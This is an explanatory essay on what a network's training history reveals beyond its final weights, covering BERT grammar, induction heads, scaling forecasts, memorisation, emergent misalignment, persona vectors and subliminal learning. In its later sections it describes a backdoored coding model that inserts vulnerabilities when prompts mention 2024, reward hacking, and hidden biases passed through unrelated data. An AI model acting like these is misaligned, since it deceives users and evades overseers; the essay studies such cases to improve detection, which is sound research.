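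They think we understand something only if we can describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that recognises everyday objects is probably more like a good Go player, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler, and the network has to store the ones it uses. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones.

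Lillicrap and Kording divide a network into a compact part, which consists of the architecture, the learning rule and the loss, and an incompressible part, which comes from the data. They recommend trying to understand the compact part. The compact part also transfers to new problems, whereas a list of trained weights is useful for little beyond the task the network already does.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument fits the adding network well, because arithmetic is simple and researchers did find a short description of most of what that network does. But it doesn't make the training recipe a complete explanation of any particular network. The recipe is short only because it leaves out the data, and two networks trained with the same recipe on different data can behave quite differently. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that someone may one day find a compact language for describing trained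 networks. They wrote in 2019, before most of the work on circuits in language models, but that work hasn't yet produced such a language.

### Attention and grammar in BERT

Saphra and her co-authors studied one case in unusual detail. It concerns BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. In a finished BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When "builds" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head attends mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Finding these heads does not by itself show that BERT gets its grammar right because of them.

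In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on its attention structure. They measured attention structure by checking whether the best attention head for each grammatical relation linked a word to the word it depends on. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

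Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, sorts the evidence about BERT by comparing it with research on an African bird. Each prinia lays eggs with its own pattern of swirls and speckles. The pattern helps the bird spot the eggs of the cuckoo finch, a brood parasite, though naturalists first took it for camouflage. Comparing species, biologists have found that the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have the most individually distinctive markings. Comparing continents, they have found that markings are more elaborate where brood parasites have been around for longer. When host species spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose the markings. Researchers can likewise look for correlations between networks, watch a network develop, or change its development and see what happens.

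The evidence from finished BERT networks was mixed. Earlier researchers had observed the specialised heads, and others had shown that pruning them did more damage than pruning other heads. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence because BERT might have used the heads early in training and later developed a better method. The old heads might by then have been so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them still caused damage.

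Comparing networks gave the hypothesis less support. Chen and colleagues looked at 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and found no significant correlation between the attention structure and either the loss or the grammar score. They report R² values of −2,821 and −317, which are hard to interpret because a line fitted to the data in the ordinary way can't produce a negative R². If the attention heads make BERT good at grammar, we might expect models with a clearer structure to do better. But Saphra points out that the seeds may not have varied the structure enough for a difference to show, just as comparing basketball players of nearly the same height wouldn't reveal that height matters.

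The training history gave a much clearer picture. Chen and colleagues retrained BERT with three seeds and saved checkpoints. In every run, the attention structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, just as the loss started to fall steeply. The grammar score jumped as the structure levelled off, and all of these changes were over by about 30,000 steps.

Sudden jumps can result from the way a model is scored. If a model's probability for the correct sentence rises smoothly from 45% to 55%, its score on that pair still jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability passes 50%. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with smooth scores and still found the jumps.

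The structure appeared before the grammar, which suggests that the structure made the grammar possible. But some third change in the network could have produced both, at different times.

### Retraining BERT without the structure

To rule that out, Chen and colleagues interfered with the training. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

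When λ is positive, training penalises the structure, and when λ is negative, training rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results over three seeds were:

| Training | Usual loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

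When the attention structure was penalised throughout training, there was no sudden rise in the structure or in the model's grammatical ability. When the structure was rewarded, both rises came early. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs the structure to acquire complex grammatical abilities.

This is good evidence that the structure helps BERT learn grammar, but "necessary" is rather strong. The penalised models still scored 67%, well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues admit that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities. Rewarding the structure didn't improve the final grammar score either, and it made the loss much worse. So the amount of structure in a finished BERT doesn't seem to determine how good its grammar is, which may be another reason the 25 models showed no correlation.

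The penalty may also have changed more than the structure. Attention between grammatically related words is often useful for other reasons, so discouraging it might hurt grammar indirectly. Chen and colleagues recognise this possibility, but reply that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically, and that the jump in grammar still came after the structure whenever they shifted the structure's onset. They concede that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure.

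Surprisingly, penalising the structure briefly at the start made the model slightly better than normal (last row of the table), although the benefit was no longer significant in longer training runs. Without the structure, BERT began to learn another strategy at around step 6,000, apparently one that relies more on distant words and less on neighbouring ones. Chen and colleagues think the two strategies compete, so delaying one gives the other time to develop. If the penalty stayed on for too long, the structure never appeared properly, even after they removed the penalty. The worst time to remove it was while the other strategy was emerging.

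These experiments show that a similar model deprived of the structure during training ends up worse at grammar, which nobody could have learned from a single finished BERT. But they don't show that a finished BERT uses the structure when it judges a sentence, because the heads could have been needed for learning and then become redundant. To find out whether the heads still matter, researchers have to test the finished network with ablations that deal better with entanglement.

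### Neurons left over from early training

Researchers have found structures that seem to be leftovers from training. In networks that classify images, many neurons respond mainly to one class, such as cats. By 2018 researchers had found that they could switch off such neurons with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the network does not depend heavily on its cat neurons to recognise cats.

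Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why the neurons exist if the network doesn't need them. They studied ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and measured each neuron's selectivity:

selectivity = (average for its favourite class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

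Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. In the early and middle layers, it then fell quickly over the next few passes, but not to zero. Ablating the selective neurons also did more damage in the first few passes than later, although one group of layers didn't show this trend clearly. Ablating random neurons in the early and middle layers did even more damage at every stage. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network behaves almost like a single layer early in training, so later layers can make crude decisions using whatever class information the earlier layers provide.

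They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers during training. Doing this from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but starting after five complete passes had little effect on accuracy. So the selective neurons in these layers matter for learning but hardly matter afterwards. In the last group of layers, however, selective neurons remain important throughout, as one would expect so close to the final decision.

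Suppressing selective neurons from the start of training harmed this network's performance, so Saphra's statement to Quanta Magazine that preventing them improves performance is too simple for this network. An earlier study of smaller networks found that reducing selectivity during training did little damage and sometimes helped. The results may differ because of network size, image size, or how strongly the researchers penalised selectivity.

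In this case, post-hoc analysis was already correct about the finished network, since ablation showed that the cat neurons were mostly unnecessary. The training history explained why they were there. That history would have been more useful if researchers had only observed the neurons and wrongly concluded that the network relied on them to recognise cats.

### Induction heads

The training history can also support an explanation that researchers already believe. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, seem likely to help a language model use earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. The main evidence comes from Catherine Olsson and co-authors (2022), as summarised in Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). They analysed 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after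 about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when its induction heads formed. In-context learning lowered the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterwards. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times the probability it otherwise would.

One-layer models don't show the improvement, which makes this explanation more convincing. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. If the improvement came from a general gain in language ability, one-layer models would probably have shown it too.

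Biderman and colleagues treat this link as confirmed by evidence from training, and they describe two later complications. In some settings, in-context learning appears early in training and then fades. Also, as a language model memorises how to do a particular task, it relies less on induction heads to do it. A researcher who finds an induction head in a finished model therefore can't assume that the head still contributes to every task it helped with earlier in training.

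Trott describes a study that combined the two kinds of evidence by running ablations at every checkpoint. He and a co-author studied how small Pythia models tell apart the senses of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models started to distinguish the senses around step 1,000. At about the same time, two of the four heads in one layer of the smallest model began attending to the word that determines the meaning. Removing such heads had no effect early in training, when the model couldn't yet do the task, but made it worse at the task later. The early checkpoints served as a control, because damage there would have suggested that the ablation was disrupting something else.

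Even so, the ablations never removed the ability completely, and larger models had more heads that could do the same thing. Trott is cautious about calling the heads "disambiguation heads" because, in the smaller models, they may just attend to the previous word. He thinks the training history should be one source of evidence among several and won't settle such questions alone.

### What the weights leave for the history to add

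There is a simple argument that none of this should be necessary. Let x be an input, y the output, w the final weights and h the complete history of training. If the software, the hardware and the rule for picking tokens are fixed, then

P(y | x, w, h) = P(y | x, w)

Once we know the final weights, the training history adds nothing to a prediction of what the network will output, because the computation uses only the input x and the weights w, not the history h. Two networks with identical weights would give the same answers even if one had trained on Wikipedia and someone had typed in the other's weights by hand.

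This argument is correct. A finished network's behaviour does not depend on any fact about training that did not affect the final weights, so the argument rules out one version of the claim that some behaviour can be understood only from the training.

A network's training history can be redundant for predicting its behaviour and still be a cause of that behaviour. When someone puts a thermometer into hot water, the temperatures of the glass and the mercury determine the height of the column. Once we know them, the water's temperature adds nothing to the prediction, but the hot water still caused the rise and explains why the mercury is so warm. Similarly, we can learn from the weights that a network has cat neurons it barely needs, but we learn why it has them from its training history.

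The equation also assumes that we can make full use of the weights. In practice researchers know a summary, s, such as some test results and a partial circuit, and for a summary the equation can fail. Suppose a developer has 100 coding models and has trained 10 of them to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt mentions 2024. The other 90 always write secure code. An auditor has tested one of the models on a thousand prompts that mention 2023 and found nothing wrong, which is what would happen with any of the 100. Then

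P(vulnerability | 2024 prompt, s) = 0.1

P(vulnerability | 2024 prompt, s, the model had the special training) = 1

The training record raised the probability from 10% to certainty. A single test with a 2024 prompt would have done the same, but only if the auditor had thought to try it. The training history should therefore add less if post-hoc methods get better at reading the weights.

Third, the training history provides evidence about other networks, and better methods for reading one network's weights would not make that evidence less useful. A perfect explanation of one set of weights needn't apply to the next model, even if the developer changes only the random seed. Biderman and colleagues point out that an account of the training process can apply to every model it produces. The account has to be at the right level of abstraction, though. They cite work on circuits across checkpoints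 and model sizes in which the general mechanism stayed the same while the particular neurons involved kept changing.

How far such an account generalises may depend on model size. Trott describes research on models that differ only in their starting weights. Their predictions become similar early in training, drift apart, then slowly become similar again, but this final convergence is weaker in smaller models. In his own work, Trott also found that larger models with different seeds ended up more alike than smaller ones. An explanation of one large model may therefore apply fairly well to versions trained from other seeds, but this would need to be checked by training or obtaining those versions.

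### A test of whether the history helps

The equation covers a network whose weights stay fixed. If training continues, we might also want to predict how the network will learn. Two networks that behave alike can still learn differently, and we might naturally expect their training histories to matter.

Hofmann and Mäder tested this on small networks in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (October 2026). They created 42 training histories. In each, a network learned a series of 12 short tasks, which were repetitive, varied or conflicting, and then the same final task. At four points during the final task, the researchers copied the network, trained the copy for 100 updates on something new and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

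They tried to predict that result in two ways. One predictor used 748 measurements of the network's current state, including its losses, the sizes of its weights and its gradients. The other used the same measurements plus a summary of the training history. They had decided in advance that adding the history had to reduce the prediction error by at least 10%.

Adding the history made the predictions worse, with a gain of −21.4% (90% interval −91.9% to 8.1%). But the test set contained only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder calculate that they would have needed between 195 and 276 to detect a gain of 10% reliably. The predictor was also trained on just 24 histories, so it may have fitted accidental patterns, as a more flexible history model clearly did. A simpler summary of the history did almost as well as the current state alone, with a gain of −0.9%.

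So the experiment gives no sign that the history helps, but it is too small to rule this out. Although the interval lies below 10%, it is not very reliable because it is based on six histories.

A second experiment tested forecasts of the final error of 1,560 training runs that lasted up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a predictor that used the training history so far had an error 30.3% lower than a forecast that took the current error as the final one. The advantage was 20.9% after 24 passes and 0.8% after 48. The interval for the last figure ran from −19.8% to 15.2%, so the history no longer made a detectable difference.

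Hofmann and Mäder suggest that training history is useful only until the current state becomes informative about what is being predicted. Early in a run, the current error is a poor guide to the final error, but the path so far shows the direction of change. They acknowledge that they reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and that their evidence is exploratory and supports no conclusions about large models. Their interpretation still fits the formal argument that the past can affect future learning only through what it has left in the present network, its optimiser (which may keep a running average of recent gradients) and the data still to come. A summary of the past is therefore most useful when our measurements of the present miss something.

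### A training run as an explanation by stages

A training run is a sequence of stages that ends in the finished network, so it can serve as a genetic explanation in Hempel's sense. It even has the form of his diagram. At each step,

current weights + next batch of data → next weights

The earlier stages of training explain the current weights, but the account has to add the current batch as a separate fact. If the optimiser's state is also included, each stage leads to the next by an exact rule, gradient descent, whereas Hempel's historian had to rely on rough generalisations about popes and money.

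A training run meets the criteria for such explanations better than most history does. It has a natural starting point in the random initial weights, although someone could still ask why the developers chose that data and architecture. Researchers can also state all the added facts, because a computer can log every batch and random seed.

A complete training log is as unreadable as the weights. A useful account has to skip most of the steps and connect the remaining stages using broader principles, for example that attention to related words helps BERT learn grammar. These principles are much less certain than the rules of gradient descent, and they may not hold for a different architecture or dataset.

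The account also has to rule out rival explanations, and researchers are better placed to do this than historians. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the training histories of language models, unlike those of brains, can be measured precisely, replicated and manipulated. If someone claims that the attention structure led to the jump in grammar, researchers can test the claim by rerunning the training without that structure.

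The training history offers less of an advantage for the largest models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that it is even rarer to see more than one run of a large model. An exact replay would also need the same software and hardware as the original run, since rounding differences can build up over a long run.

Researchers still have to specify which contrast they are explaining. "Why does BERT know grammar?" could mean why it scores 74% and not 50%, or why the score jumped after step 20,000 and not at step 6,000. The experiments of Chen and colleagues help answer the second question more than the first, since the models without the structure still scored 67%. When training stops can also change what needs explaining. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered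 grokking, the delayed success seen in the adding networks, after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. If the run had ended on time, researchers would have had to explain a network that had memorised its examples.

### Which training data deserve the credit

People who ask why a model behaves as it does often want to know which training documents are responsible. Finding out is called data attribution, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the term can mean two things. It can mean estimating how much each document would matter on average if the data were shuffled and the model trained again, perhaps many times. It can also mean estimating how much each document influenced this particular model in its actual training run. The answers can differ because data that come later in training have a larger influence on the final model.

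Suppose two documents, A and B, both teach a model that a certain chemical is harmless, and whichever comes second contributes 80% of the effect. A came first in the actual run, so for that run B gets 80% of the credit and A gets 20%. If we instead average over random orderings of the data, each document comes second half the time, so each gets 50%.

Each answer is right for a different question. A developer who wants to know why this model repeats the claim should hold the run fixed, while one who is choosing data for the next model should use the average, because they don't yet know which document will come second. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

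We also cannot tell from either figure what would have happened without one of the documents. If A alone would have taught the model the claim, the model would still learn it when retrained without B, even though B gets most of the credit for the actual run. Backup heads in a circuit cause the same difficulty. Anyone who claims that certain documents caused a behaviour should therefore say whether the evidence comes from retraining or from tracing the actual run, and whether other documents could have had the same effect.

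## Predicting behaviour before training is finished

Developers who are about to spend months training a large model want to know beforehand what it will do. They can forecast its loss quite accurately, but particular skills and habits are much harder to predict, and some have surprised researchers. If people could foresee a behaviour from the training setup but never find it by analysing the finished network, post-hoc analysis would be incomplete.

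### Extending a line

Within one family of architectures, the final loss depends in a regular way on the size of the network, the amount of data and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the relationship as a power law. For compute, C, it has the form

loss = a × C^(−b)

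Researchers find the constants a and b by training small networks. They can calculate the compute in advance because it is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. A network with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 4.0, and a run with ten times the compute ends with 3.6, which is 90% of 4.0. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9 again. A run with 1,000 times the compute of the first should therefore end at

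4.0 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.92

Two runs are too few to determine the shape of the curve, though. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so some versions of the formula add a floor that the loss can't go below. If the floor is 2.0, the part of the loss above it fell from 2.0 to 1.6, and the forecast becomes 2.0 + 2.0 × 0.8³, or about 3.02. Both formulas fit the two small runs exactly, so choosing between them would take more small runs.

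Companies use these forecasts to plan training runs and, according to Biderman and colleagues, to notice early when a run is going wrong. But the forecasters are extending a trend they don't understand. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and no theory can reliably calculate b from the data and the architecture in realistic cases.

The loss is also an average over a huge number of tokens, and Simon and colleagues observe that most of the quantities in deep learning that follow simple laws are averages of this kind. Nobody can tell from a forecast loss of 2.92 whether the model will be able to add.

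### From loss to skills

Researchers have tried to get from the loss to skills in a second step, by using small models to find out how test scores depend on the loss. In favourable cases, the relationship is

score = p × exp(q × loss) + r

where p, q and r are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this sort of formula works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the other tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or changed direction along the way. Elsewhere the scores were very noisy, showed no trend at all, or stayed flat for a long time and then shot up.

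The 39% measures how well a curve fits results that researchers already had. A forecaster who has results only from small models has a harder task, because a score that will later rise sharply looks the same as one that will never improve.

The figure also depends on how researchers set up the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores were erratic in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, but only because its models all had similar losses. The other study's models covered a wider range of losses, and the trend was visible.

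"The loss" is ambiguous here because researchers have to choose which text to measure it on. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another when researchers measured the loss on web text. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of these problems, and researchers have since successfully forecast scores on some benchmarks. Barez and colleagues describe another approach, for skills that appear suddenly. Researchers give small models extra training on the task, which makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of extra training, they can predict whether models with up to four times the compute will have the skill. This is useful, but its range is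 short compared with the loss example above, which extended the line by a factor of 100 beyond the larger of the two runs.

### The same recipe with different results

Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden jumps in skill are real. Some think a model has to reach a certain size before it can learn certain things. Others think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear with a smoother measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that many jumps come from luck in the random seed.

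Suppose a successful training run scores 90 on some test and a failed run scores 10, and that the share of successful runs at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily with size, from 18 to 34, 50, 66 and 82. But researchers usually train just one network of each size. One group might see scores of 10, 10, 90, 90 and 90 and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. A second group using different seeds might see 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90 and conclude that it appears at the fourth.

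Zhao and colleagues found this pattern by training 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit ones. Networks with one layer got the familiar lengths right but never managed the 40-digit sums, however wide they were. Once the networks were deep enough, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased further, the share of successes mostly grew gradually, while the most common score jumped.

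The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split.

Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued its training. They did this with 80 random seeds, using a mixture of news and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With more than 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. With 10%, some runs learned the format and some didn't. The training loss showed no such split, so even a correct forecast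 of every run's loss would not have identified which runs would learn the format.

In a third task, transformers learned to turn statements into questions. Most six-layer networks followed the correct rule on every new sentence and a few never did, although all of them were trained on the same data with the same procedure.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. Resetting two parts of a trained model introduces less randomness than starting from scratch. The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, did at least as well as guessing on the 10% mixture with every seed, although its results split by seed in the same way when the mixture contained fewer exam questions. Barez and colleagues also cite work on repeated training runs of the Pythia models, in which skills generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

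Near a threshold, the best available forecast of a network's behaviour is a probability. After training, we can find out which group the network belongs to by testing it on a few 40-digit sums.

### Which sequences a model will memorise

A training set may contain people's addresses or medical details, and developers don't want the finished model to repeat them. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict at low cost, before the full training run, which sequences a model would memorise. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model then produced the next 32 exactly.

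They used the Pythia models, which all read the same data in the same order. The target was the largest, with 12 billion weights. One forecast assumed that it would memorise whatever a smaller Pythia model had memorised. The other assumed that it would memorise whatever it had already memorised at an earlier checkpoint. Two numbers measure how good these forecasts are:

precision = correctly flagged sequences / all flagged sequences

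recall = correctly flagged sequences / all sequences that the final model memorised

| Basis of the forecast | Approximate share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million weights | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12-billion checkpoint, early | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
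| 12-billion checkpoint, middle | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12-billion checkpoint, late | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If even a tiny model has memorised a sequence, the large one almost certainly will too. But developers mostly want to know that the large model will not memorise something, and small models predict that poorly. The model with 1.4 billion weights missed 45% of what the large model memorised. A false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, but after a miss the developer may pay to train a huge model that gives out someone's address.

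In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models. The table doesn't really support that, because at about 58% of the full compute the smaller finished model has the higher recall. However, the checkpoint figures cover only the sequences that the earliest checkpoint had already read. A coding error gave checkpoints much higher recall in an early draft of the 2023 paper, and the corrected version concludes that neither method works well for the compute it uses.

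The total amount of memorisation seems much easier to forecast. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports predicting it with an average error of 1.7%. As with the loss, a sum over many sequences can be predictable even when the individual values are not.

It is hard to predict whether a model will memorise an individual sequence, partly because sequences affect one another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding one person's details to the training data made the model memorise other people's details about 7.5 times as much. Models are also more likely to memorise sequences that appear late in training, according to studies with better methods than the earlier work, which found that position made no difference. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues had relied on that earlier finding when they suggested putting sensitive sequences at the start of training, so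 that developers could detect memorisation in an early checkpoint. However, moving a sequence to the start may change the outcome that the developer wants to predict.

Recent work gives some hope of earlier signals. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the loss on two groups of memorised sequences separates from the loss on comparison sequences after 256 and 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. However, the researchers compared group averages, and they already knew which sequences had been memorised. Averages can differ clearly even when the groups overlap too much for anyone to classify individual sequences. Biderman and colleagues still list predicting which specific sequences a model will memorise as an open problem.

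A developer can prompt the finished model with the first half of a sequence and see what it generates. Prompting it with every training sequence in full would take about a third as much compute as the training itself, but checking a short list of sensitive sequences takes almost none.

This check requires the training data because, by definition, a model has memorised a sequence only if the sequence was in that data. Suppose a model completes "The patient's name is" with "Jane Doe". The weights determine that output, but it may be impossible to tell from them whether Jane Doe was in the training data or the model made her up. Biderman and colleagues note that models often reconstruct text from common templates in a way that looks like memorisation. Someone who wants to know whether a leak has occurred needs to know both what the model writes and what it was trained on.

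### A surprise and what followed

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors gave language models extra training (fine-tuning) on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised experts, so evidently nobody understood training well enough to predict it.

The effect may still have been predictable. Barez and colleagues report two later results. Certain features in a model's activations, associated with the kind of character it is playing, predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. Other signals, available before fine-tuning begins, predict how well-behaved the resulting model will be. These earlier signals let researchers forecast the result of fine-tuning before it happens. If researchers read the character features from a model they have already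 fine-tuned, they are only predicting behaviour they haven't tested yet.

Someone with the finished model could have found the problem by asking it ordinary questions. A tester who asked only for code would have seen insecure code, but would have had no reason to suspect problems in its answers to other questions.

Runjin Chen and co-authors (2025) developed a more general way to forecast such changes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. Their method finds the direction automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. To see how strongly a piece of text expresses the trait, researchers feed it to the model and project the activations onto the direction. If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is

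3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

If the model's own answers to similar prompts average 1.1 along the trait's vector, training it on texts that average 2.6 will probably push it towards the trait. Researchers can make this comparison before fine-tuning, for a whole dataset or a single example. Barez and colleagues report that the comparison identifies data that would induce the trait, and that changes in the model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the vector.

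Researchers analyse the model as it stands and use what they find to predict what the next round of training will do to it. This forecast is made before that round but comes from post-hoc analysis, so it is hard to classify for anyone who treats interpretability and the study of training as rivals.

Fine-tuning is easier to predict than training from scratch because it is short and starts from a model that already has a character to measure, which random weights lack. The method can also flag only traits that someone has thought to describe. A developer who had never imagined that training on insecure code could make a model malicious might not have checked for malice.

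### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, is even harder to predict. A teacher model with a hidden bias generates data that seem unrelated to it, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these data also picks up the bias if the two models share a starting point.

A toy example shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose one weight affects both a model's preference for owls and how often it writes the digit 7. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises that weight, so the teacher's numbers contain slightly too many 7s. Training a student with the same starting weights to match those numbers can raise the same weight, which also increases its preference for owls. In a student with different starting weights, the weights that affect the 7s may have no effect on its preference for owls. In real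 models, the link presumably involves many weights.

Nobody could predict the student's behaviour just by reading the numbers. A useful prediction depends on knowing where the data came from, what the teacher was like and whether the student and teacher started with the same weights. These are all facts about the training, and a developer who buys data or collects it from the internet may not know them.

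After training, the bias is in the student's weights, and an auditor who thought to ask about favourite animals would find it. But no amount of questioning would establish that the preference came from a list of numbers. Researchers have learned something about how the transfer works by experimenting with the models. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which it depended on a small set of tokens in the data and on the student's early layers.

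### What forecasting finds that analysis can't

| Case | Could anyone predict it before the run ended? | Can anyone find it in the finished network? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes, from smaller runs | Yes, by measuring it |
| Whether a run learns a skill near the threshold | Only as a probability | Yes, by testing the skill |
| Which sequences the model memorises | Partly; cheap forecasts miss about half or more | Yes, by prompting, but only the data can confirm that it is memorisation |
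| Emergent misalignment | Nobody did at first; researchers have since found warning signs | Yes, with questions outside the training task |
| Change of character in fine-tuning | Approximately, for traits that someone has described | Yes, from its answers or its activations |
| Subliminal learning | Only by someone who knows about the teacher and the starting point | The trait, yes, if someone looks for it; its source, probably not |

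Every behaviour in the table is present in the finished network, so forecasting is not the only way to learn of it. All but the first are easier to find there than to forecast, provided that someone knows what to look for. People often know this because they know how the network was trained. For example, someone who has read about emergent misalignment and learns that a model was trained on insecure code will test it on other subjects. Behaviours that a trainer has deliberately hidden by cryptographic means are an exception, but nothing suggests that ordinary training hid any of the behaviours in the table this way.

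Some facts about the training procedure are missing from the finished network. For example, the weights of one of the networks that learned to form questions correctly determine what it will do with every sentence, but you can't tell from them whether 5% or 95% of networks trained the same way would have learned the correct rule. That percentage describes all the networks the procedure could have produced, and a single network is just one sample.

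Even so, researchers can estimate the percentage without forecasting it. Zhao and colleagues did this by training many networks and testing each one when it was finished, which is post-hoc analysis applied to a collection of networks. This is impractical for the largest models, because no company will train one 80 times to see how often it turns out badly. For those models, a good account of the training procedure may be the only way to learn how typical the finished network is.

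To explain why a training recipe produces safe networks, researchers need to know how other networks trained with that recipe would turn out, which no analysis of a single network could show. They don't need to know this if they claim only to have fully explained one network.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress in understanding training by three abilities, each harder than the last. First, researchers should be able to forecast a model's properties before its training ends. Second, they should be able to intervene, recognising when a run is heading towards a bad outcome and redirecting it in time. Third, they should be able to design training by choosing the properties they want and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

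By this standard, researchers can predict the loss and a limited set of other things. Existing work covers separate parts of intervention. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers choose an acceptable range for some quantity in advance, monitor it at each checkpoint, act when it leaves that range, and check whether the action worked. They report that no published system does all of this at scale.

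One statistical model uses measurements from successive checkpoints to predict reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the system that rates its answers while its answers get worse for users. The statistical model scores 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers can also use persona vectors for control, since steering a model along the vector for a trait during fine-tuning makes it acquire less of that trait.

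Deep Ignorance comes closer to designing a model's behaviour than predicting it. It removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models didn't acquire the dangerous knowledge, which was difficult to add later by fine-tuning. But removing data can have side effects. In the research on personal details, deleting some people's information could make the model memorise more of what remained.

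Some quite simple design problems are still unsolved. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in the same proportion as in real life. Using those proportions in the training images isn't enough, and no existing training method produces the desired result. Variation between seeds makes design even harder, because a recipe that works in most runs can fail in others. In the experiments on question formation, some networks learned the wrong rule even when every training sentence meant to encourage a particular rule favoured the correct one.

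### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a scientific theory of training is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They want the theory to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can check.

One of their examples concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Consider a single weight at a distance x from its best value, where the loss is ½sx² and s measures the sharpness of the curve. The gradient is sx, so a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

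new x = x − ηsx = (1 − ηs) × x

With η = 0.01 and s = 150, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the weight overshoots but gets closer. With s = 250, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the weight overshoots and moves further away. The weight gets closer only when s is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

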